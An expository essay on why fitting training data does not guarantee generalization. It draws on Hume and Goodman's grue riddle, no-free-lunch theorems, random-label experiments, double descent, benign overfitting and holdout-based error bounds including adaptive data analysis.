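# Why checking that a hypothesis fits data does not certify how it generalizes

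## What do "fits the data" and "generalizes" mean?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that read medical scans are all built this way. The builders can check such a system against examples with known answers, but its users care about other inputs, which nobody has checked. Success on those other inputs is called generalization. Learning theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies when success on the checked examples gives good grounds for expecting generalization. Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Leslie Valiant founded it between about 1970 and 1984. Philosophers have studied nearly the same question, which they call the problem of induction, since the eighteenth century.

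### Training error, true error and the source of the inputs

Suppose an animal shelter wants software that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and its staff have labelled 1,000 photographs. A *hypothesis* is any rule that maps inputs to outputs, here photographs to "cat" or "dog". A trained neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights) is a hypothesis, and so is the rule "always answer cat". The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses that the learning procedure could return. For a network of fixed design, this class contains every rule that some setting of the weights produces.

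*Training error* is the share of the training examples that a hypothesis gets wrong. A model that mislabels 20 of the shelter's 1,000 photographs has a training error of 2%. A model "fits the data" when its training error is low, and anyone with the photographs can measure that error by counting the model's mistakes.

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2023) explains that the standard theory assumes a fixed but unknown probability distribution governs which photographs turn up and which labels go with them. This is the *training distribution*, D. The theory also assumes that the training examples are *i.i.d.*, meaning they are independent draws from that one distribution, so no photograph influences the next and the source does not change over time. The *true error* of a hypothesis under D is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from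 D. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly, because D is unknown and the shelter has only 1,000 draws from it.

Now a second shelter buys the software. Its camera and lighting are different, and it may have more puppies. The distribution that a model's inputs come from in use is the *deployment distribution*, D′. A hypothesis has a true error under D′, just as it does under D. D′ may be the same as D, but the definitions don't require this.

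Someone who reports that the software works may therefore mean that it fits the 1,000 photographs, that it has low error on fresh photographs from the same shelter, or that it has low error at the other shelter. People often confuse these claims, but none of them implies the next. A program could store all 1,000 photographs with their labels and answer "dog" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but if half the shelter's animals are cats, its true error under D would be about 50%. Ordinary testing at the first shelter would expose that program within minutes, but a model that does well there and badly at the second shelter is harder to detect.

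### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A network learns to tell cats from dogs until it does extremely well on the training distribution. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. The network is then given an image whose top-left pixel is yellow.

Two hypotheses matter here. One answers according to the animal; call it "cat". The other answers according to the animal when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when the pixel is yellow. Call it "cat XOR pixel", after the logical operation "exclusive or", which yields 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (Write 0 for cat and 1 for dog, 0 for red and 1 for yellow.)

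| Animal | Top-left pixel | "cat" answers | "cat XOR pixel" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | cat | cat |
| dog | red | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | dog | cat |

The training photographs all fall in the top two rows, where the hypotheses agree, so both have zero training error. If the first shelter's camera always produces a red pixel, both also have zero true error under D, and more photographs from that camera would not distinguish them. If a share *q* of the second shelter's photographs have a yellow pixel, "cat" still has zero error there, but "cat XOR pixel" has error *q*, which is 1 if that shelter's camera always produces yellow.

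A small change to the set-up makes the error different for each of the three claims. Suppose the first camera produces a yellow pixel once in every 1,000 photographs. The chance that a training set of 1,000 contains no yellow pixel is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, "cat XOR pixel" has a training error of zero, a true error under D of 0.1%, and a true error of 100% at the shelter with the yellow camera.

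Aaronson and colleagues chose this example because neither they nor anyone else seriously expects a practical system to fail on it, yet the classical theorems cannot explain why it wouldn't. The two hypotheses fit the photographs equally well, and a network can represent them nearly equally easily. Even when the training distribution, the deployment distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class are all fixed, the outcome depends on which of the fitting hypotheses the learner returns by default. Whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit just as well is called its *inductive bias*. If networks do return "cat", they do so because of their inductive bias, since the photographs don't favor either hypothesis.

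### Hume's problem

David Hume raised the general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. Bread that looks a certain way has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them. Hume thought that reasoning from the loaves they have eaten to the next one would need the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same", and he asked what could support that principle.

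The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot establish that nature is uniform, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that people infer the future from the past by custom or habit, not by reasoning. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that such inferences lack justification or was only describing how the mind works.

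The circularity reappears in machine learning when someone defends an inductive bias by its record, arguing that a kind of network will do well on the next problem because it did well on earlier ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) responds with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the first generation contained all possible functions in equal proportion, only one in nineteen of the survivors will pass a test on a new number, which is the same as chance. Selection helps with the new number only if the original population already leaned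 towards suitable functions. Learning from earlier problems therefore also needs a bias that those problems did not supply.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, accepted Hume's conclusion and in 1946 raised a further problem. Even if people are entitled to project past regularities into the future, they still need a way to decide which ones to project.

An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations predict different colours for an emerald first examined after *t*.

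The red pixel example has the same structure as Goodman's puzzle. The time before *t* corresponds to the red pixel and the time after it to the yellow one. "Green" corresponds to "cat", and "grue" to "cat XOR pixel". In both puzzles, all the evidence comes from cases where the rival hypotheses agree. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, thinks Goodman's puzzle is more disturbing than Hume's because, although people may have to live without a justification for their expectations about the future, it is worse if they cannot even explain what their own assumptions are.

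The form or length of a definition cannot show that "grue" is more contrived than "green". Most people first object that "grue" depends on an arbitrary date, just as "cat XOR pixel" depends on an irrelevant pixel, and that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, should rule out both. Goodman's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out in full, uses a companion word, "bleen". An object is bleen if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen". That definition mentions a date and has exactly the same form as our definition of "grue".

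The symmetry in the pixel example can be shown with algebra. Let *c* stand for the animal and *p* for the pixel's color, and let *z* = *c* XOR *p*. Applying XOR with *p* again undoes the first, so *c* = *z* XOR *p*. For a learner that receives *c* and *p* as inputs, "cat" is a single symbol and the rival rule, *z*, is a compound of two. For a learner that receives *z* and *p*, the reverse is true. If this second learner is trained on red-pixel photographs and chooses the simplest rule that fits, it will choose the rival, which fails on photographs with a yellow pixel.

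The same difficulty arises when we compare whole classes of hypotheses instead of single ones. Ebtekar and colleagues again work with the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and with three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule *f*₁(*x*) = *x* fits. So does *f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), since the added product is zero at each of the three points. The rules disagree at 0, where *f*₁ gives 0 and *f*₂ gives −352, which wraps round to 9. Each rule belongs to a class of 361, *f*₁ to the straight-line rules *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ and *f*₂ to the rules *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, so class size gives no reason to prefer either. The cubic class looks contrived because somebody built it after seeing the data, but a reader with no prior preference for straight lines could not tell that from the class itself.

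Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version for descriptions in a programming language. For any finite body of data, any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, and any ordering of those hypotheses, there is a language in which their description lengths follow that order. Scorzato gives the shortest illustration: any theory, however convoluted, can be written as "Ξ = 0" by defining a new symbol Ξ that combines all its assumptions.

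### Ways of choosing a vocabulary

Goodman's proposed solution was *entrenchment*, which means preferring the words that people have used most in past predictions. "Green" has a long record and "grue" has almost none. This describes what people do, and Goodman did not offer it as proof that the practice will succeed. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it still fails as a solution. It also leaves a gap for machine learning, because a newly built network has no history of using one concept over another.

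Later proposals aim for a firmer basis than usage. Scorzato reports that no solution has won wide acceptance in 70 years and proposes one based on measurement. A theory has to list the quantities that people can measure directly, each with a central value and an ordinary error bar, and disguises like Ξ generally fail that condition. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They prefer hypotheses that depend on few of these features, and they prove a theorem about when such hypotheses generalize to new inputs. This preference favors "green", which depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, over "grue", which also depends on the date. It is less decisive for photographs if the features are raw pixels, because "cat" may already depend on thousands of them and "cat XOR pixel" adds at most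 one.

Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with *accessibility*, roughly how short a program can reach a hypothesis from the information a learner already has. A predictor that settles on *f*₁ after the first observation is easy to write, but one that settled on *f*₂ that early would need the later observations built into it.

I find the measurement and accessibility proposals more promising, but all of the proposals rely on something outside the training examples: a history of usage, a set of instruments, a list of features, or background information.

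### Certificates and their premises

A *certificate* is a result that bounds a model's error, together with the premises under which the bound holds. The central guarantee in Sterkenburg's account has this form. It lets us choose a margin, say 3 percentage points, and a confidence level, say 95%. For a suitable hypothesis class, there is then a sample size above which, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the training examples, the learner returns a hypothesis whose true error under D is within 3 points of the best in the class. This holds for any D. The best hypothesis in the class may still be poor. If its error rate is 40%, a model with an error rate of 43% satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only fresh draws from D, so "cat XOR pixel" can have a valid certificate from the first shelter and mislabel every animal at the second.

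Some premises are easy to check. Anyone can count the examples and the mistakes, and a mathematician can work out whether a class is suitable. The shelter can make the i.i.d. premise true by design. If it has an archive of 50,000 photographs, it can use random numbers to pick each of the 1,000 that staff will label, returning each pick to the pool before the next. Those 1,000 are then independent draws from the archive, and D is the archive.

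The premise that D′ equals D, by contrast, concerns photographs that nobody has taken yet. A yellow pixel on the first day at the second shelter would refute it, but no collection of red-pixel photographs can confirm it, for the reason Hume gave.

That need not lead to general scepticism. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) defends a local view, on which a learning method is justified relative to a model, meaning the assumptions its user brings to a particular problem. It rejects the assumption, which it finds in Hume's argument and much of the modern discussion, that inductive methods need a general postulate that the world is friendly to induction. On this view, the shelter needs a reason to think that the next camera resembles the last one in the respects the software depends on, but it doesn't have to show that nature is uniform. An engineer who has inspected both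 cameras may be able to supply that reason.

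## What does a perfect fit to the training data show by itself?

Two rival rules fitted the red-pixel photographs equally well. For most training sets, an enormous number of rules fit, and counting them shows how much someone can conclude from a perfect fit if they know nothing about how the learner chose among those rules.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose each input is a list of 20 yes-or-no answers, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A rule gives every input a label, 0 or 1. Once someone has labelled 1,000 inputs, the other 1,047,576 can still take either label, so 2^1,047,576 rules fit the data perfectly.

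For any unseen input, each fitting rule can be paired with the rule that differs from it only on that input. Both rules fit the data, but they give opposite outputs on that input. Exactly half of the fitting rules therefore output 1 there, and half output 0.

If every fitting rule is equally likely to be the true one, a learner's predictions on the unseen inputs are as accurate as guesses about coin tosses. For more than 99.99% of the fitting rules, the learner's error on those inputs is between 49.8% and 50.2%. This is true whether the learner studied the 1,000 examples or ignored them.

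Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, and David Wolpert published early versions in 1992. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* gives an example small enough to check by hand. An algorithm predicts which of two outcomes will occur on each of three days, and it sees the outcomes of earlier days before each prediction. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

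The argument depends heavily on the equal weighting. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies it as the crucial step, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for replacing it with weights that favour labelings a short program could produce. Under their weights, one algorithm can do well on all structured problems. But we cannot work out which weights to use from the 1,000 examples. Both "cat" and "cat XOR pixel" predicted every label, so someone who thought "cat" 1,000 times likelier before seeing the red-pixel photographs should still think it 1,000 times likelier afterwards.

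A weaker version of the theorem needs no weights. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that every learner that sees at most half of the inputs does badly on some problem. A perfect rule exists for that problem, but the learner has at least a 10% chance of returning a rule with an error of 10% or more.

### Networks that fit random labels

A real network might escape the counting argument if its design and training could produce only a small share of the possible rules. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on the image classifiers of the day. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so the photographs carried no information about their labels. They trained the same networks on the real labels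 and on the random ones with the same training settings, and repeated the experiment with ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The results below come from networks trained without *regularizers*, techniques such as penalties on large weights that make a network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

| Network and images | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
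|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks fitted random labels almost as well as the real ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. But after training on random labels, they did no better on the test photographs than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand.

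Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can fit any labels. Suppose there are *n* different images of *d* numbers each. The network uses *d* weights to combine each image's numbers into a single number that no other image shares, and the images are ordered by that number. It has *n* units, with thresholds set so that the first unit switches on just before the first image, the second switches on between the first and second images, and so on. Only the first unit is active on the first image, so its output weight can be set to give that image any label. The second unit's weight can then correct the answer on the second image without changing the first, and each later unit does the same for its own image. The network needs *d* combining weights, *n* thresholds and *n* output weights, or 2*n* + *d* parameters in all. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which they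 cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the total is 102,352, compared with 1,649,402 in their small Inception network.

Suppose someone reports that this Inception network reached 100% accuracy on its 50,000 labelled training photographs, and we want to know whether the labels follow any pattern. The network reaches 100% whether or not they do, so the report doesn't change how likely it is that a pattern exists.

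A perfect fit is much stronger evidence when the learner can only choose among 1,000 rules written down in advance. If 1,000 photographs have coin-flip labels, the chance that any of those rules fits them all is at most 1,000/2^1000, or about 10^−298, so a perfect fit from this learner is overwhelming evidence of a pattern. The first learner got the same score, but it would have done so even if the labels had been random.

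Training can reach more than a small, well-behaved subset of the labelings the network can express. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if it couldn't, random labels would have produced a high training error in the experiment, and they didn't. For the same reason, error bounds that depend only on the size of the hypothesis class are vacuous for these networks.

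### Double descent

A perfect fit by itself is not a reason to expect poor generalization either. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's view that a model which gets every training example right has fitted the noise as well as the pattern, and will usually do badly on new examples. This view is based on a U-shaped curve, in which test error first falls as the hypothesis class grows, because the model captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to capture noise.

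Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to the right. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, increasing the number of *features*, which here are fixed random functions of the image, each with an adjustable weight. Test error followed the U and peaked when the number of features reached 10,000, the number of training images, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They called this *double descent* and also found it in small neural networks and in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

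The peak comes from a change in how many settings of the weights fit the training data. With fewer features than examples, generally no setting fits every example. When the numbers are equal, one setting does, and its weights may have to be extreme to reproduce every chance variation in the sample. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings fit, and Belkin and colleagues' procedure picks the one with the smallest *norm*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

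Extra features allow a smaller norm because they spread the fit over more weights. If *p* weights must add up to 1, for instance, the smallest-norm solution sets each to 1/*p*, and the sum of their squares is 1/*p*. In one demonstration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points exactly with 40 features and then with 4,000. The norm, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

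*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that double descent occurs even in ordinary linear regression, where we can calculate the peak. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with *p* independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, and the label noise has variance 1. On average, the noise adds *p*/(99 − *p*) to the squared error on fresh inputs when *p* is below 99, and 100/(*p* − 101) when *p* is above 101.

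| Number of features, *p* | Squared error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

In each of the last four rows, the model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, but the harm from the noise is about 900 times smaller with 1,000 features than with 102.

Noise causes only part of the error, because keeping the norm small also shrinks the weights that carry the real pattern. With features like these, Hastie and colleagues found that total error is lowest with fewer features than examples, and that a well-tuned penalty on the weights always beats an exact fit. But when the pattern follows a few strong directions that many features share, the error can keep falling as features are added, and an exact fit can be the best choice.

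The preference for small weights is essential to the second descent. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which the learner preferred weights close to a randomly chosen point rather than close to zero. The further that point was from zero, the worse the large models performed, until the second descent faded.

Builders of large models may never see the peak in test error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it.

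### Benign overfitting

A model can also fit wrong labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. The CIFAR-10 experiments showed signs of this. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing.

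Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) when this happens for the smallest-norm fit. As an illustration, suppose a learner must exactly reproduce the noisy labels of 100 training examples. Each input has one strong feature of variance 1, whose true weight is 1, and 10,000 irrelevant weak features of variance 0.0001 each. The label noise has variance 1, so even the true rule has a mean squared error of 1 on fresh examples.

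A single moderate weight on the strong feature can capture the real pattern, and the learner sets that weight to about 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99, where the added 1 is the total variance of the weak features. The noise is unrelated to the strong feature, so the learner has to fit it with tiny weights on the 10,000 weak features. A fresh input has unrelated values for those features, so their contributions mostly cancel and add only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the squared error. The inaccuracy in the strong feature's weight adds about another 0.01. The model has memorized 100 noisy labels, and its squared error on fresh inputs is about 1.02, when the best possible is 1.

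This no longer holds if the weak features are too few or too strong. With only 200 of them and the same total variance, the noise is spread over too few weights, and the error roughly doubles, to about 2. With 10,000 weak features that each have a variance of 0.01, those features fit part of the real pattern, and the strong feature gets only about half its true weight. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, in general, the weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples and their total variance must be small compared with the number of examples.

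Most of this theory concerns one norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that with other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data follow a normal distribution. So we cannot tell whether a perfect fit to noisy labels is harmful without knowing both the learner's preference and the data distribution.

Even when overfitting is benign, the training error is a poor estimate of the true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if noise makes even the best possible rule get 10% of labels wrong, no model has a true error below 10%. A model that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of zero, so its true error is at least 10 percentage points higher, however many examples there are.

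### Do soft preferences explain these effects?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that one idea, *soft inductive bias*, explains all of this and that neural networks are not special. Soft inductive bias means allowing a hypothesis class that can fit anything while preferring some of the fitting hypotheses to others.

Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. If the penalty doubles with each power, a weight of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the penalty and a weight of 1 on *x*^10 adds 1,024. When the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. When the data are noise, the learner fits them by using the high powers, despite the larger penalty. With such a penalty, a degree-150 polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, yet still describe structured data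 reasonably well when trained on that instead.

There is strong evidence that neural networks are not special. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. Double descent appeared in print as early as 1989, and *Fit without fear* (2021) lists earlier examples of large models that did not overfit, including random forests. The calculations above required only linear regression.

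Researchers disagree about where a network's preference comes from. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) trace it to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the examples. In their account, adjustments that help many examples add up, so they have more effect than adjustments that help only one.

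One illustration uses four training examples, each with a private feature that predicts its own label. In the "real" version of the data, all examples also share a feature that predicts every label. The shared feature's weight grows four times as fast as each private feature's weight, and training ends with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. The model outputs −0.8 for a fifth example whose correct answer is −1. In the "random" version, there is no shared feature, each private weight grows to 1, and the model outputs 0 for the fifth example. The model fits the four training examples perfectly in both versions.

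Wilson thinks the training method matters less. Other researchers had drawn network weights at random until a setting fit the data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This suggests that most settings that fit the data also generalize well. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues' more basic objection is that Wilson's explanation relies on the simplicity of the individual hypothesis the learner returns, while classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a *class* of hypotheses. They know of no comparable theorem for individual hypotheses. An individual hypothesis is simple only relative to a language, as Goodman's riddle showed. Wilson also appeals to bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that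 these bounds are tight only if the models that fit happen to be compressible under weights chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the problem.

Results from Zhang and colleagues support the objection. They fitted handwritten digits exactly with the smallest-norm solution, first from raw pixels and then after passing the images through a standard filter. The norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, so the smaller norm did not indicate which of these two fits would predict better.

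Wilson says the preference works because real-world data also lean towards low complexity. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the world and may hold better in some fields than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work finding that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for data in tables.

Wilson's account of how a network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well seems right, but it doesn't explain why the hypotheses networks tend to learn are so often close to the truth. Recent authors still treat that as unsolved. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls generalization by networks that can memorize their data "one of the great challenges" of the field and develops ways to directly measure a network's bias toward particular hypotheses. Zhao (2026) surveys the competing theories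 in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that each identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions.

Any full explanation of generalization will have to involve the learner. The small Inception network and the plain network both fitted all 50,000 real CIFAR-10 labels, so their training accuracy gave no basis for choosing between them. On new photographs, Inception was right 86% of the time and the plain network 52%. Inception applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, which suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears.

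Wolpert makes the general point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well a learner generalizes depends on how closely its preferences are aligned with the rules that occur in the world. Training accuracy doesn't measure that alignment. It is evidence about new inputs only when we also know something about the learner, such as which labels it would have failed to fit, or which of the rules that fit the data it prefers and why that preference suits the problem.

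## What does a good score on held-out data certify?

In Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, only the scores on the test photographs showed that the networks had learned nothing useful. These photographs were *held-out data*, examples that builders keep out of training and use only for testing. A score on such data comes with a guarantee that takes a few lines of algebra to derive and applies to any model, regardless of its size or training method.

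### One model, one test

Suppose the animal shelter settles on a model and then draws *n* fresh labelled photographs at random from D. The probability that the model mislabels each photograph is its true error, *p*. The test therefore works like *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and the test error is the share of heads. Averaged over all the test sets the shelter might draw, the test error equals *p*. We still need to know how far the error on a single test set is likely to be from *p*.

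The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on this in 1963. Score each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, subtract *p* from each score, and call the sum of the results *S*. The test error exceeds the true error by more than a margin ε when *S* is greater than *n*ε. For any positive number λ, that is the same as *e*^(λ*S*) being greater than *e*^(λ*n*ε). The probability that a positive quantity exceeds some level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the photographs are independent, the average of *e*^(λ*S*) is a product of *n* equal factors, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most *e*^(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most *e*^(*n*λ²/8 − λ*n*ε). Setting λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives *e*^(−2ε²*n*). The same argument covers a test error that is too low, so the two cases together give *Hoeffding's inequality*:

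Probability that test error and true error differ by more than ε ≤ 2*e*^(−2ε²*n*)

With 10,000 test examples, the right-hand side equals 5% when ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 5% of the test wrong, the shelter can state with 95% confidence that its true error is between 3.6% and 6.4%. The 95% describes the procedure, in which the measured error would be off by more than the margin for at most one test set in 20, on average. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a true error near 50%. For an error near 5%, an exact calculation narrows the margin to about 0.4 points.

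Tang's University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Machine Learning* (2026), name i.i.d. data as the only assumption behind using test error to estimate true error. But the coin-toss argument is valid only if the model is also independent of the test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states explicitly that whoever chose the model must have done so without any contact with the test examples. The derivation doesn't depend on the hypothesis class, so the guarantee holds even for networks that can memorize anything.

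### Rare failures

If the model makes no mistakes, a simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. A model with true error *p* passes *n* tests without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 tests and a true error of 0.3%, this probability is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So after 1,000 clean tests, the shelter can be 95% confident that the true error is at most about 0.3%. For *n* clean tests, the limit at the same confidence level is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

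This *zero-error rule* requires many tests to rule out rare failures. If the first shelter's camera produces a yellow pixel once in 1,000 photographs, "cat XOR pixel" still has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000. It takes about three million tests without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million, or about 4.7 million if the test plan allows one failure. At ten seconds per photograph, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to label three million. With a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

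Testers often look for failures by trying inputs they expect to cause trouble. This finds rare failures much faster than random testing does. But inputs chosen for their difficulty are not draws from D, so a search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate.

### Choosing the best of many models

Builders usually test many models and keep the best. If all the models exist before the test, the guarantee needs only a small correction. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that the chance that at least one of *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most 2*k* *e*^(−2ε²*n*). With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 and 3.0 points for a million.

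The winner's score is still likely to be too high. Suppose the shelter tests 1,000 models on 1,000 photographs, and each model has a true accuracy of exactly 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best score will typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, at about 93%, which is three points higher than the model's true accuracy. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the excess is usually smaller, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that it can be substantial.

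The remedy is to test the winner again on photographs that weren't used to choose it. Builders therefore often set aside some examples as a *validation set* for choosing between models, and others as a test set that they use once, at the end. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and, after using each one, treating it as a validation set.

### Learning from earlier scores

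The correction for *k* models fails once people design new models in response to earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that involves no learning about the subject. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers come from coin flips, so that no method can beat 50% on new questions. An attacker submits 1,000 random answer sheets and keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, which beat it by only 0.4 points on average. The attacker then answers each question the way most of the kept sheets did. Because each kept sheet is right slightly more often than wrong, the majority vote scores about 57% on the test.

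The margin for 1,000 models chosen in advance was 2.3 points, but the score of one more submission, built using their scores, is off by 7 points. Blum and Hardt prove that the error from using earlier scores in this way can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of models scored and *n* is the number of held-out examples. For models chosen in advance, the error grows only in proportion to √((log *k*)/*n*).

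An analyst can do similar damage unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored 63% on the held-out examples and 50% on fresh ones. The held-out score was inflated because the analyst had already used those examples to select the features.

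*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) provides the theory behind this experiment. If people choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, plain test averages can fail after a number of questions only proportional to *n*. Adding a suitable amount of random noise to each answer raises the limit to roughly *n*². A much slower algorithm can handle exponentially many questions. The noise works by making the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. This property was originally meant to protect people's records. Someone who sees only these answers can learn about D as a whole, but learns too little about individual test examples to fit their peculiarities.

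Thresholdout, the 2015 method, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average score on the held-out data. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so all the analyst learns about the held-out score is that it is close to the training score. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added. In the random-label experiment, this stopped the analyst from overfitting. When 20 of the features carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

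Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is simpler and was meant for competitions. It announces a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, the announced score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Few sequences of announcements are therefore possible, so the correction for many models can cover every model that a competitor might build in response to any of them. For *k* submissions scored on *n* examples, the error is at most proportional to (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples give 0.09 for the Ladder and 0.32 for ordinary scoring under attack.

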